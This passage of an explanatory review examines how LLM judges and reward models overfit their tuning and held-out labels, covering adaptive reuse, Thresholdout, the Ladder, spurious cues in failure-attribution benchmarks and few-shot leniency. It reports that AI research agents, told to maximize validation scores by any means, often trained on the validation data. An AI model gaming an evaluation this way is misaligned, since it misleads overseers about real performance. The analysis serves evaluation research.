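All five judges used the tuned prompt, but only DeepSeek got worse. This may be because the researchers chose the wording by looking at DeepSeek's verdicts. A phrase that happens to tip DeepSeek towards the right rating on a few borderline sentences won't necessarily do the same for Kimi. This would inflate DeepSeek's tuning score and leave the other judges' scores nearly unaffected. If the revisions had instead filled the prompt with rules that fitted only the 540 sentences, the other judges should have lost agreement too.

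The evidence for overfitting is still weaker than it appears from the table. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell by 6.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is 5.3 points, mostly because the held-out sample is small. The fall is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten. The fall in weighted kappa is stronger evidence, at slightly over two standard errors if weighted kappa behaves like an ordinary correlation. This estimate is rough because a few 1-versus-5 disagreements among 108 sentences can change weighted kappa substantially.

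Selection noise is also too small to explain the whole fall. On 540 labels, the standard error of DeepSeek's exact agreement is about 2.2 points. Selection noise alone would overstate agreement by 6.7 points only if the researchers had kept the best of more than 600 unrelated versions, or far more if the versions were correlated. Edits aimed at known mistakes can overfit faster than random rewording, and an unlucky held-out sample could account for the rest of the fall. Some overfitting is likely, but 108 labels are too few to measure how much.

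The researchers also used the held-out results when they chose Kimi as their main judge. Claude Opus 5 agreed slightly better with the held-out labels but cost too much to run on the full dataset. Kimi's held-out score is therefore subject to selection bias, but the effect is probably small because there were few candidates, cost played a large part in the decision, and Kimi's scores on the two samples were almost identical.

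The choice of judge changed the study's result. With DeepSeek as the judge, sentences written from altered facts scored 0.177 points lower than sentences written from true facts. With Kimi, the difference on the same sentences was 0.049 points, about a quarter as large. Kochelka and colleagues note that DeepSeek's figure alone would have supported a clear claim that models struggle with facts they don't believe. They also note that DeepSeek's overall agreement with them on the tuning sample, where 81% of its ratings were within a point of theirs, would not have revealed the problem.

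But overfitting may not be the reason for the larger effect. Even a judge whose accuracy was measured fairly can grade one group of sentences more harshly than another. DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning labels, so choosing a model by its score on those labels would have favoured a different one. Kimi was biased too: compared with the researchers, it was too generous by 0.35 points on sentences from true facts and by 0.16 on sentences from altered ones. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect Kimi measured. The labelled sample over-represents difficult sentences, so one can't simply subtract the bias from the measured effect, but the bias leaves open whether the effect exists at all.

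### Tuning on ten or twenty examples

When the tuning set is very small, a judge's accuracy on it can be far from its accuracy on other data. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on a small set of code directories, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories. Wahi gives the tuning set's size as 15 directories in two places and 10 in another.

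The full set appears to include the tuning directories, which would make the gap wider than it looks. A rate of 51.9% is 28 matches out of 54. If 12 of those matches came from 15 tuning directories, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. If 8 came from 10 tuning directories, it matched 20 of the other 44, or 45%.

Some of that gap may come from differences in the labels rather than from overfitting. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. The other 39 labels came from a model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers to within 0.3 points on average. The judge may have done worse on those partly because it was compared with a different grader. Wahi acknowledges that most of the benchmark measures agreement with a model.

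The 51.9% may be slightly too high because it was the best result from six versions of the prompt on the same 54 directories. The other five scored between 42.6% and 46.3%. The best version put the judge's reasoning before its score and beat the average of all six by 5.9 points. If the versions were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the best of six would beat the average by about 4 points by luck. The best version also had the smallest average error in its scores, so there may be a real improvement, but 54 labels are too few to distinguish it from the effect of picking the highest of six results.

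In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden report a similar shortage of labels. Their judge grades ChatInvent, AstraZeneca's AI assistant for drug discovery. Five experts rated the assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, including completeness and clarity. The researchers drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of the questions and tested the judge on the other 10. Its agreement with the experts' majority rose from 0.800 to 0.862, on a measure that gives half credit for ratings one step apart.

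Ten questions with four ratings each give 40 ratings, so the improvement is equivalent to removing five one-step disagreements. The test questions were also less independent than the split implies:

- Granqvist and colleagues had compared four models on all 30 questions before choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, so the ten test questions had already influenced that choice.
- The 30 questions came from a pool of 100, which consisted of 20 basic questions in five phrasings each. If the sampling and the split had been random, about six of the ten test questions would have had a rephrased version of themselves among the 20 tuning questions, though usually with different molecules.

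The researchers also report that tuning made the judge less strict about completeness, reducing its one-step disagreements with the experts from seven to five. The average biases they give, −0.12 before tuning and −0.08 after, match those disagreements averaged over all 30 questions, so the comparison seems to include questions that supplied the examples. Adding examples may well have improved the judge, but the test is too small and too close to the tuning data to show by how much.

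### A reward model that improved after overlap was removed

One well-known case seems to show the opposite. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 pairs of answers and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model succeeds if it scores the better answer higher. The benchmark's maintainers then warned that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with benchmark prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained both models.

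With the overlapping pairs removed, the smaller model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's.

The result is good evidence that this overlap was not the reason the models ranked near the top of the leaderboard. It doesn't show that training on a benchmark's labels is harmless, because the overlap was in the prompts, and seeing a prompt in training gives a much smaller advantage than seeing which answer is labeled as better. For the removed pairs, a language model had written new answers and another reward model had ranked them, so the training data did not necessarily contain the benchmark's answers or labels.

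The comparison also has several limitations. After the removal, 460 benchmark prompts still matched something in the training data, down from 673, although removing those matches as well made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop retraining the models. The changes were also uneven, with the smaller model losing 1.1 points on ordinary chat and the larger one losing 1.5 points on difficult chat. Familiar prompts could also have raised the scores while conflicting preferences lowered them, so that the two effects cancelled out. Comparing each model's accuracy on benchmark items with and without matching prompts, before and after the removal, would help separate these effects.

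Removing prompts also doesn't stop developers from using benchmark scores to make choices. Liu and colleagues compared eight training objectives on RewardBench and kept the one with the highest average, 93.8. The runner-up scored 93.7, so this choice probably added little to the score. Further filtering of the training data later raised their two models' scores to 95.5 and 96.8. Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether those scores reflected better reward models or overfitting to the benchmark.

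## Repeated use of one held-out set

The first time the retailer's team tests a judge on its 200 held-out answers, it gets a fair estimate of how well that judge will agree with staff on similar answers. Suppose an early version agrees on 79%. The team rewords the prompt, tests it on the same answers and gets 81%, so it keeps the new wording and tries another change. Nobody has read the held-out answers, but the prompt now depends on them because the team used them to choose the wording. Repeatedly testing on the same held-out set, with each new attempt shaped by earlier results, is called adaptive reuse.

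Adaptive reuse can do more damage than testing a fixed list of prompts and keeping the best. Suppose a team works in ten rounds, each time testing four edits to the previous round's best prompt. It tests only 40 prompts, but it could have ended up with any of about a million (4¹⁰). *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) shows that the information a team takes from its labels adds up over the rounds. With 200 labels, the paper's upper bound on the average overstatement is 9.6 percentage points for 40 prompts written in advance and 18.6 points for the ten rounds. The actual overstatement is usually smaller, and the guarantees were conservative when Li and Long chose among 64 ways of picking prompt examples for a banking task.

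### How small accidents add up

The inflation grows fastest when someone combines versions that each did slightly better than chance by luck. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a competitor who submits random guesses, sees the scores, and then submits the majority vote of the guesses that scored above half. If 100 random judges graded 200 pass-or-fail items, about half would score above 50%, and those would average about 53%. The best judge would score about 59%, but the majority vote of those above 50% would match about 65% of the held-out labels. On new answers, that vote would be right only half the time.

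A team that adds a line to its evaluator's prompt whenever the line raises the held-out score accumulates small gains, some of which are due to chance.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a seemingly careful analyst. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of 1 or −1, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst calculated each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets, and kept the attribute only if the two correlations had the same sign and were each at least one standard error (0.01) from zero. The analyst then took the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations and added up their values, flipping the sign of those with a negative correlation. The classifier predicted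 1 if the total was positive and −1 otherwise.

This classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks. Their holdout correlations average about 0.015, so each attribute alone predicts only 50.6% of the holdout labels. But the sum of 500 independent attributes with that small edge has the same sign as the label about 63% of the time. The two scores matched because the analyst had used both sets to choose the attributes, so the match is not as reassuring as it would normally be.

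Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap, which resamples the data, would have helped. Cross-validation changes which labels serve as the test, but it reuses the same labels, and the analyst remembers which attributes did well on them. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives a similar example in which testing fails even when the analyst tests each hypothesis on a different random subset of the data.

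This is consistent with the advice from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who recommended cross-validation on condition that researchers repeat the selection within each split. A program can do this because it can start from scratch for each split, but someone who has spent two weeks reading a judge's mistakes can't forget them between splits.

### How Thresholdout works

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout that answers an analyst's queries about the held-out set. The analyst can use the tuning data freely but learns about the held-out data only through these answers. For the retailer, each query would be a version of the judge, and the program would check its agreement rate. The team might set a threshold of 4 percentage points and a budget of 10.

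1. The program adds a small random number to the threshold.
2. The team submits a version of the judge, and the program calculates its agreement on the 600 tuning labels and on the 200 held-out labels.
3. The program compares the gap between these two rates with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise for this comparison.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the tuning agreement, which the team already knew. The team learns only that the two rates are close.
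5. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the held-out agreement with some noise added. It also reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

For a version with 84% agreement on the tuning set and 82% on the held-out set, the program would probably return 84%. For a version with 91% and 82%, it would probably return something near 82% and reduce the budget to 9. The team can therefore test many versions if few of them overfit. When Dwork and colleagues gave their simulated analyst Thresholdout instead of direct access to the held-out set, overfitting to that set essentially disappeared. In another simulation, where 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

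The noise hides the effect of individual labels. Suppose a new phrase in the prompt corrects the judge's verdict on one held-out answer, which raises agreement by half a point. A team that sees exact scores will notice and keep the phrase. If the program adds a point or two of noise, the team can't tell whether the phrase helped, but it will still notice an improvement of eight points. This idea is formalized in differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal records. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of each possible output. If no single label noticeably affects the scores, the team has little chance to fit its judge to the quirks of those labels. Each noisy score still reveals a little about the labels, so the program needs a budget.

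Short answers also protect the held-out set by limiting how many different judges the team can end up with. If the team follows a fixed method for revising its judge, ten yes-or-no answers can lead it to at most 1,024 judges, one for each possible sequence of answers. A held-out set large enough to measure 1,024 judges written in advance is therefore large enough to measure whichever one the team ends up with. An exact score on 200 graded answers has 201 possible values, so ten such scores allow about 10²³ sequences.

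### Programs that reveal less

SparseValidate, also by Dwork and colleagues, lets the team ask only yes-or-no questions about the held-out set, such as whether agreement there is more than five points below agreement on the tuning set. It limits the number of questions, m, and the number of yes answers, or alarms, B. If a question would raise a false alarm on fresh data with probability p, then under adaptive reuse the probability is at most mᴮ × p. When alarms are rare, nearly all the answers are no, so they reveal little about the held-out set. The drawback is that the team can't learn the judge's actual agreement from an alarm.

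In Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout, the researcher tests hypotheses one after another, learns only whether each one passed, and stops after k passes. If the researcher runs s tests, each with a false-pass probability of at most p, the chance of accepting any false hypothesis is at most sᵏ × p. This suits a team that wants one acceptable evaluator and doesn't need to know how badly the rejected versions did.

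Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder reports a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. One version sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Each reported improvement raises the score that later submissions must beat, so lucky improvements soon become rare. Blum and Hardt tried the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels. Scores from the method used by Kaggle, a competition platform, became badly inflated as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true scores. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder's rankings were almost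 identical to Kaggle's. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the rerun tested only whether the Ladder did any harm.

The Ladder needs many labels for a strong guarantee. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many. The number also grows in proportion to how many accounts a participant uses, which would matter if several people on a team each kept their own running best. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) slowed the growth with precision by adding randomness, so that halving the error takes between five and six times as many labels.

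The Ladder can fail badly when there are few labels. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 cases, 40 of them for the leaderboard, with 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. Their attacker submitted every feature in turn, kept the last one to produce a reported improvement, and then looked for a second feature to add to it. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed a squared error of about 0.4. The true error was about 1, no better than always guessing the average. Few people would make that many submissions by hand, but an automatic prompt optimizer that adds one instruction at a time could follow much the same procedure. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest averaging the score over random resamples of the leaderboard data before releasing it.

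All these programs withhold something for a mathematical reason. Hardt and Ullman, and Steinke and Ullman, proved in 2014 that if certain cryptographic problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions from n data points. *Climbing a shaky ladder* explains that the Ladder avoids this limit because it estimates only the best result so far. The limit has little bearing on judges. For 200 data points it is about 40,000 questions, and sampling error would be a problem for the retailer's team long before it had tested that many versions.

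### What works with a few hundred labels

Thresholdout comes with a proof, but the proof needs a very large held-out set. Suppose the retailer wants to test 50 versions, with a budget of 10, and wants 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. In the theorem, m is the number of queries, B the budget, τ the tolerance and β the acceptable chance of failure. The theorem sets the noise level σ and then the number of labels n:

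σ = τ / (96 × ln(4m / β)) = 0.05 / (96 × ln 4,000) ≈ 0.000063

n ≥ 16B / (σ × τ) = 160 / (0.000063 × 0.05) ≈ 51 million

Dwork and colleagues also prove an alternative condition, but here it requires about 2.3 billion labels and becomes the better choice only when the budget exceeds about 20,000. The numbers are so large because the noise must be small enough to keep every answer close to the truth, yet large enough to hide the effect of any one label. Both are possible only if each label has a tiny effect on the average.

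Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulation used 10,000 holdout points, a threshold of 0.04, a noise setting of 0.01 and a different type of noise. Those settings prevented overfitting in the simulation, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Much of the 51 million probably comes from the method of proof rather than a real need. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, tightened the guarantees for Thresholdout and then tried to make it fail. Even their most damaging queries caused much smaller errors than the guarantees allowed. They also found that such guarantees were often no better than those from splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each query. Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets the analyst propose an estimate and a margin of error by any method,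 then checks both against held-out data. It becomes stricter after each failed check. In their experiments it began to beat simple splitting at about 2,000 data points.

Yes-or-no answers require far fewer than 51 million labels. Suppose SparseValidate raises an alarm whenever tuning and held-out agreement differ by more than 2.5 points, and the team wants every held-out figure to be within 2.5 points of the truth. Without an alarm, the tuning agreement is then within 5 points of the truth. For 50 questions and at most 10 alarms, there are about 13 billion possible sequences of answers, and the counting argument requires about 25,000 labels, which is still more than 100 times what the retailer has.

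Running Thresholdout on 200 labels with the looser settings wouldn't work well either. If a judge's true agreement is 82.5% and it hasn't overfitted, the gap between its scores on 600 tuning labels and 200 held-out labels has a standard error of 3.1 points. That gap would exceed 4 points about 20% of the time, even without Thresholdout's noise. An unlucky split would affect most versions of the judge in the same way, so they could use up Thresholdout's budget without any overfitting.

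With so few labels, a team can still get a useful answer if it learns only whether each version of the judge passed. Suppose the retailer wants to rule out judges whose true agreement is 80% or lower. It fixes the number of looks and the pass mark in advance, and stops at the first pass. Under the Generic Holdout's rule, the risk of accepting an inadequate judge stays below 5% if the probability of a false pass at each look is below 5% divided by the number of looks. The table treats the 200 answers as independent.

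| Looks allowed | Matches needed out of 200 | Chance that a judge with 85% agreement passes | Chance that a judge with 90% agreement passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 55% | 99% |
| 5 | 174 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 178 | 6% | 73% |

Going from one look to 50 raises the pass mark by only eight answers, but the team will reject more judges that are good enough, especially those only slightly better than 80%. The retailer's pass marks should be somewhat higher than these, because its 200 answers come from only 50 questions. A pass also doesn't give the team an accuracy figure it can publish. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout for that.

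A one-sided check can also help. Dwork and colleagues point out that overfitting often matters only when the tuning score is too high, so the program can ignore gaps in the other direction. If the retailer sets the alarm at 6 points, a judge that hasn't overfitted will trigger it about 3% of the time. A judge whose tuning score is 10 points too high will trigger it about 90% of the time, but one whose score is 3 points too high will do so only about 17% of the time. A judge that doesn't trigger the alarm may therefore still have overfitted by a modest amount.

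Wahi used a similar arrangement for AI agents that improve themselves. The controlling program splits the test cases once, never shows the agents the held-out ones, and records only the held-out pass rate after each round, as a warning sign rather than a target. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and one more or fewer would have made it 15.8 or 5.3 points. The result is encouraging but too imprecise to show that the two gains were equal. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases each, which Wahi considers enough to reveal only gross failures.

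### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with much less overfitting than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes two influential studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If adaptive reuse had been the main cause of the drop, many of those improvements should have disappeared. Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final results on separate data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

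There have been exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, but some were chosen because their gaps were the largest, so they don't indicate how common large gaps are.

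Researchers have proposed several explanations for why reuse usually does so little harm, and some apply to judges better than others:

- Mania and colleagues point out that competing models tend to make similar predictions, as reworded versions of one judge prompt do, so testing many of them is like testing a few.
- Feldman and colleagues show that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many possible labels. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, but a pass-or-fail judge has only two, so it gets little of this protection.
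- Zrnic and Hardt model analysts who are swayed mainly by recent results, and who therefore exploit the data less than a determined adversary would.
- Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a new version clearly beats the old one are effectively running the Ladder themselves. A team that keeps every half-point gain is not.

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words and so can't contain much information about the test data. They had AI research agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks. One task was to train a reward model on human preferences, with 5,000 examples for validation (the data the agent could repeatedly test on). Across up to several hundred attempts per task, scores on the validation data stayed close to scores on untouched data. A second agent then tried to reproduce each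 improved model from a description of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), without access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, its model came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it. On all eight tasks, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. A team may therefore lose very little performance by hiding exact scores.

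This is good evidence that ordinary reuse is fairly safe with thousands of labels for at least one kind of evaluator, but weaker evidence for small sets. For classification tasks with 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula guarantees that the first model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7. With the retailer's 200 labels, those margins are 12 and 24 points.

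*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organizers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program tuned an agent's prompts using a judge's scores on 24 validation tasks. The tuning raised the average score on 500 tasks about other topics from 0.702 to 0.781, but the gain on the validation tasks was larger and overstated the improvement. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

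The risk also depends on what the optimizer can see. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the model at each checkpoint from a 128-token description. It fell short in all 38 of those cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. A team could try the same check on a judge by having a fresh model write a new prompt from a short summary of the tuned one, then testing whether the new prompt achieves similar held-out agreement.

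## Held-out labels with the same faults as the tuning labels

Scoring an evaluator on fresh labels corrects for the noise it picked up in tuning, but not for errors that recur in every label. A judge that rewards only length can therefore keep scoring well if the retailer's staff favour long answers when labelling.

### What a clean split leaves in place

A label can be broken into three parts:

label = quality + b × cue + noise

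Quality is what the label should record, such as whether the customer got a correct answer. The cue is a surface feature, b is how strongly it sways the labeller, and noise is whatever varies by accident from one label to the next. Covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, is one measure of how closely an evaluator's scores follow the labels. It has three matching parts:

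Cov(score, label) = Cov(score, quality) + b × Cov(score, cue) + Cov(score, noise)

The last term is positive on the tuning set because tuning fits the evaluator to some of the noise. It averages zero on held-out labels, and it is the only term a clean split changes. The cue term is just as large on held-out labels, however many labels the team collects.

A cue that happens to accompany quality in the data can mislead an evaluator even when b is zero and every label is correct. Suppose 138 of the 150 good answers in the retailer's held-out set contain a link to the shop's policy pages, but only 8 of the 50 bad ones do. A judge that passes all the answers with a link and no others agrees with staff on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%, compared with 82.5% for the retailer's actual judge. If a redesign then puts a link in every answer, the link judge will pass every answer, including all the bad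 ones.

When some labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator can look worse than a flawed one. Suppose staff wrongly pass 20 of the 200 answers because those answers sound confident, and label the rest correctly. A judge that copies the staff's labels agrees with them 100% of the time, even though it is wrong on those 20 answers. A judge that is always right agrees with the staff only 90% of the time, so a team that tunes for agreement will prefer the first judge.

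### Judges that learned where the reasoning stopped

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found a cue that a clean split missed almost completely. They studied benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. To do this properly, the judge has to compare steps, for example to notice that the agent is about to put down a book it never found.

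One of these benchmarks, Who&When Pro, contains failures with known causes. It creates them by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to cause an error, then letting the run continue. In the runs of one agent, ALFAgent, which plays text games, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. In 310 of the 311 runs, the faulty step is therefore the last one with reasoning. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignores what the reasoning says.

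Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small open models on the ALFAgent labels, twice each. They divided the runs into five folds by task, so no judge graded a task it had trained on. They then moved the cue by having another language model write a sentence of plausible reasoning for every empty step after the error, leaving the rest of the log unchanged.

| Judge | Accuracy, original runs | Accuracy, reasoning added after the error |
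|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 0.6–2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 64.0–68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |

On the original runs, the fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. With the cue moved, they lost 31 to 99 points, while the other judges lost at most 9. The new text was probably not confusing enough to explain the larger losses, because a simple classifier that reads one step at a time, and so cannot see where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points. Xu and Gao also added one generic sentence to many steps. The fine-tuned judges lost 1 to 59 points when the sentence came after the error, but the two judges tested with it before the error, which left the cue in place, lost nothing.

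The benchmark's construction created the cue, but fine-tuning made the judges depend on it. The same 8-billion-parameter model lost 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 31 to 36 points after. The held-out folds didn't reveal the fault because every run in them came from the same error-injection process. Splitting by task protects against repeated questions but can't expose this fault.

The larger fine-tuned model was still the most accurate judge in the table after the cue moved, scoring 17 to 22 points higher than its untuned version. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught it something useful besides the cue, but it may also have taught it a second cue. The simple classifier found the faulty step in all 311 original runs from wording alone, giving weight to words such as "already" and "keeps". Xu and Gao could not determine whether this wording openly describes the mistake, which would make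 it legitimate evidence, or is only a trace of the injected instruction.

### Four tests for a cue

Xu and Gao propose four tests, none of which needs new labels. In input restriction, the tester gives a simple predictor only part of the input and measures how well it predicts the labels. If a rule that checks only for links reaches 90% on the retailer's answers, the same score from a judge is no evidence that it understood the answers. This test shows that a cue is available, but not that a judge uses it. For example, GPT-4.1 could have used the point where ALFAgent's reasoning stops, but its accuracy suggests that it didn't.

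Cue following checks whether the judge uses the cue. The tester moves the cue without changing the quality and sees whether the verdicts change. The retailer, for example, could add links to bad answers and remove them from good ones. Xu and Gao measure both how often the judge's answer moves to the cue's new position and how far its accuracy falls. The first measure alone would have been misleading, because at most 26 of the roughly 310 correct answers from any fine-tuned judge moved to the new last step with reasoning. The judges' other new mistakes fell elsewhere after the error, so the judges depended on the cue without following it exactly.

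Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the items that a cue-only rule gets wrong. The link rule fails on 20 of the retailer's 200 answers. A judge that relies entirely on links would get none of those 20 right, while one that reads the answers might get 15. The test is uninformative if the rule almost never fails, as with ALFAgent, where it fails on only one run. The test can also make a judge look better than the rule when it is worse, because it leaves out the items the rule gets right. On 168 logs from a video agent, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 faulty steps that a rule of always blaming the final step missed. But it missed 39 that the rule found, so it was less accurate overall.

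The last test, aggregation, recalculates a comparison with a different mix of items or a different measure. AFTraj, another benchmark, contains 108 injected errors and 55 natural failures. A classifier that was trained on other AFTraj tasks and sees only the words of the current step got 82 of the 163 right, the same number as GPT-4.1. But the classifier got 66% of the injected errors right, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, and 20% of the natural failures, compared with 55%. If half the failures had been natural, GPT-4.1 would have led by about 8 points. Some of the difference between injected and natural failures may reflect subject matter, since every coding failure in AFTraj is injected.

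The choice of measure matters as much on a third benchmark, Aegis, where the judge names all the faulty agents in a conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, and a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%. When only naming the exact set of faulty agents earned credit, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule scored 1.5%.

A team can only move a cue it already suspects, although a simple word classifier can find cues that nobody expected. All four tests also treat the labels as correct, so none of them can detect the labellers' mistakes.

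### Examples that make a judge lenient

A team can introduce a cue through the labelled examples in its judge's prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in four such examples. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. On the NExT-QA benchmark, the judge accepted 82% of answers when three of the four examples were accepted answers. With three other sets of examples, which were balanced or mostly rejections, it accepted an average of 55%. A researcher who reported the acceptance rate as the video system's accuracy would have reported a figure 26.8 points higher with the first set than the average with the other three. On MSVD-QA, the difference was 15.6 points.

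The examples also affected how the video system worded its answers, so Ahmad and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a fixed set of 200 answers per benchmark. Two people labelled each answer, and a language model settled their disagreements. The table shows the results for NExT-QA, where 56.5% of answers were acceptable according to the human labels. The agreement figures are calculated from the error counts, and the last column assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when 75% of answers are good.

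| Examples (yes : no) | Judge accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement | Agreement if 75% were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| 2 : 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| 2 : 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 66.6% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 76.4% |

The judge with mostly accepted examples was far too lenient, but its agreement with people was unremarkable, and higher than that of one judge with balanced examples. If 75% of the answers had been good, as in the retailer's held-out set, it would have had the highest agreement of the four, but only 1.4 points more than a judge that accepts everything. A team that has labeled most of its answers good could easily draw mostly good examples for the prompt, then choose the lenient judge because most of the held-out answers are labeled good too. Comparing the judge's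 acceptance rate with the human rate would reveal the leniency.

Tuning caused this fault, since the team chooses the examples and the answers were the same each time. The evidence that the bias runs in one direction is weaker. A set of mostly rejected examples did not make the judge noticeably stricter, perhaps because the judge already leaned towards accepting, but Ahmad and colleagues tried only one such set. The lenient set also had a different mix of question types. They argue that this can't explain the jump, because accuracy varied by only about 9 points between question types. But that comparison covers the questions the judge was grading, and doesn't show how the question types in the examples affect the judge. When the prompt contained only one example, a "yes" example raised the average acceptance rate by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA, which supports their explanation.

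Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging over several sets. Averaging matters because NExT-QA scores with one example ranged from 53% to 71%, depending on which example they drew. Balancing removes the leniency but doesn't make the judge reliable, since its agreement with people was still only fair.

### Benchmark labels made with another model

If a language model supplies both the training labels and the test labels, an evaluator can score well by learning that model's preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, suspected that RewardBench had this problem. Their Nvidia reward model beat the larger of the two Skywork models overall, by 94.1 to 93.8, but trailed it on difficult chat, by 85.7 to 91.4. They attributed the gap to three groups of items that, they said, used GPT-4's judgements as the correct answers. Skywork's training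 data included a dataset with GPT-4 judgements.

Multiplying their percentages by the group sizes in Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced RewardBench, gives the number of pairs each model got right:

| Group of difficult-chat items | Pairs | Nvidia model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups with human labels | 280 | 249 | 252 |
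| GPT-4 altered the instruction | 92 | 80 | 90 |
| GPT-4 wrote the worse answer | 47 | 34 | 43 |
| Answers from MT-Bench, chosen by rating | 37 | 28 | 32 |

The three disputed groups account for 23 of the 26 pairs separating the models. Those 23 pairs are worth about 1.3 points of the overall score, four times the difference between the models' totals. This pattern is consistent with the accusation, but the description of the labels is largely wrong.

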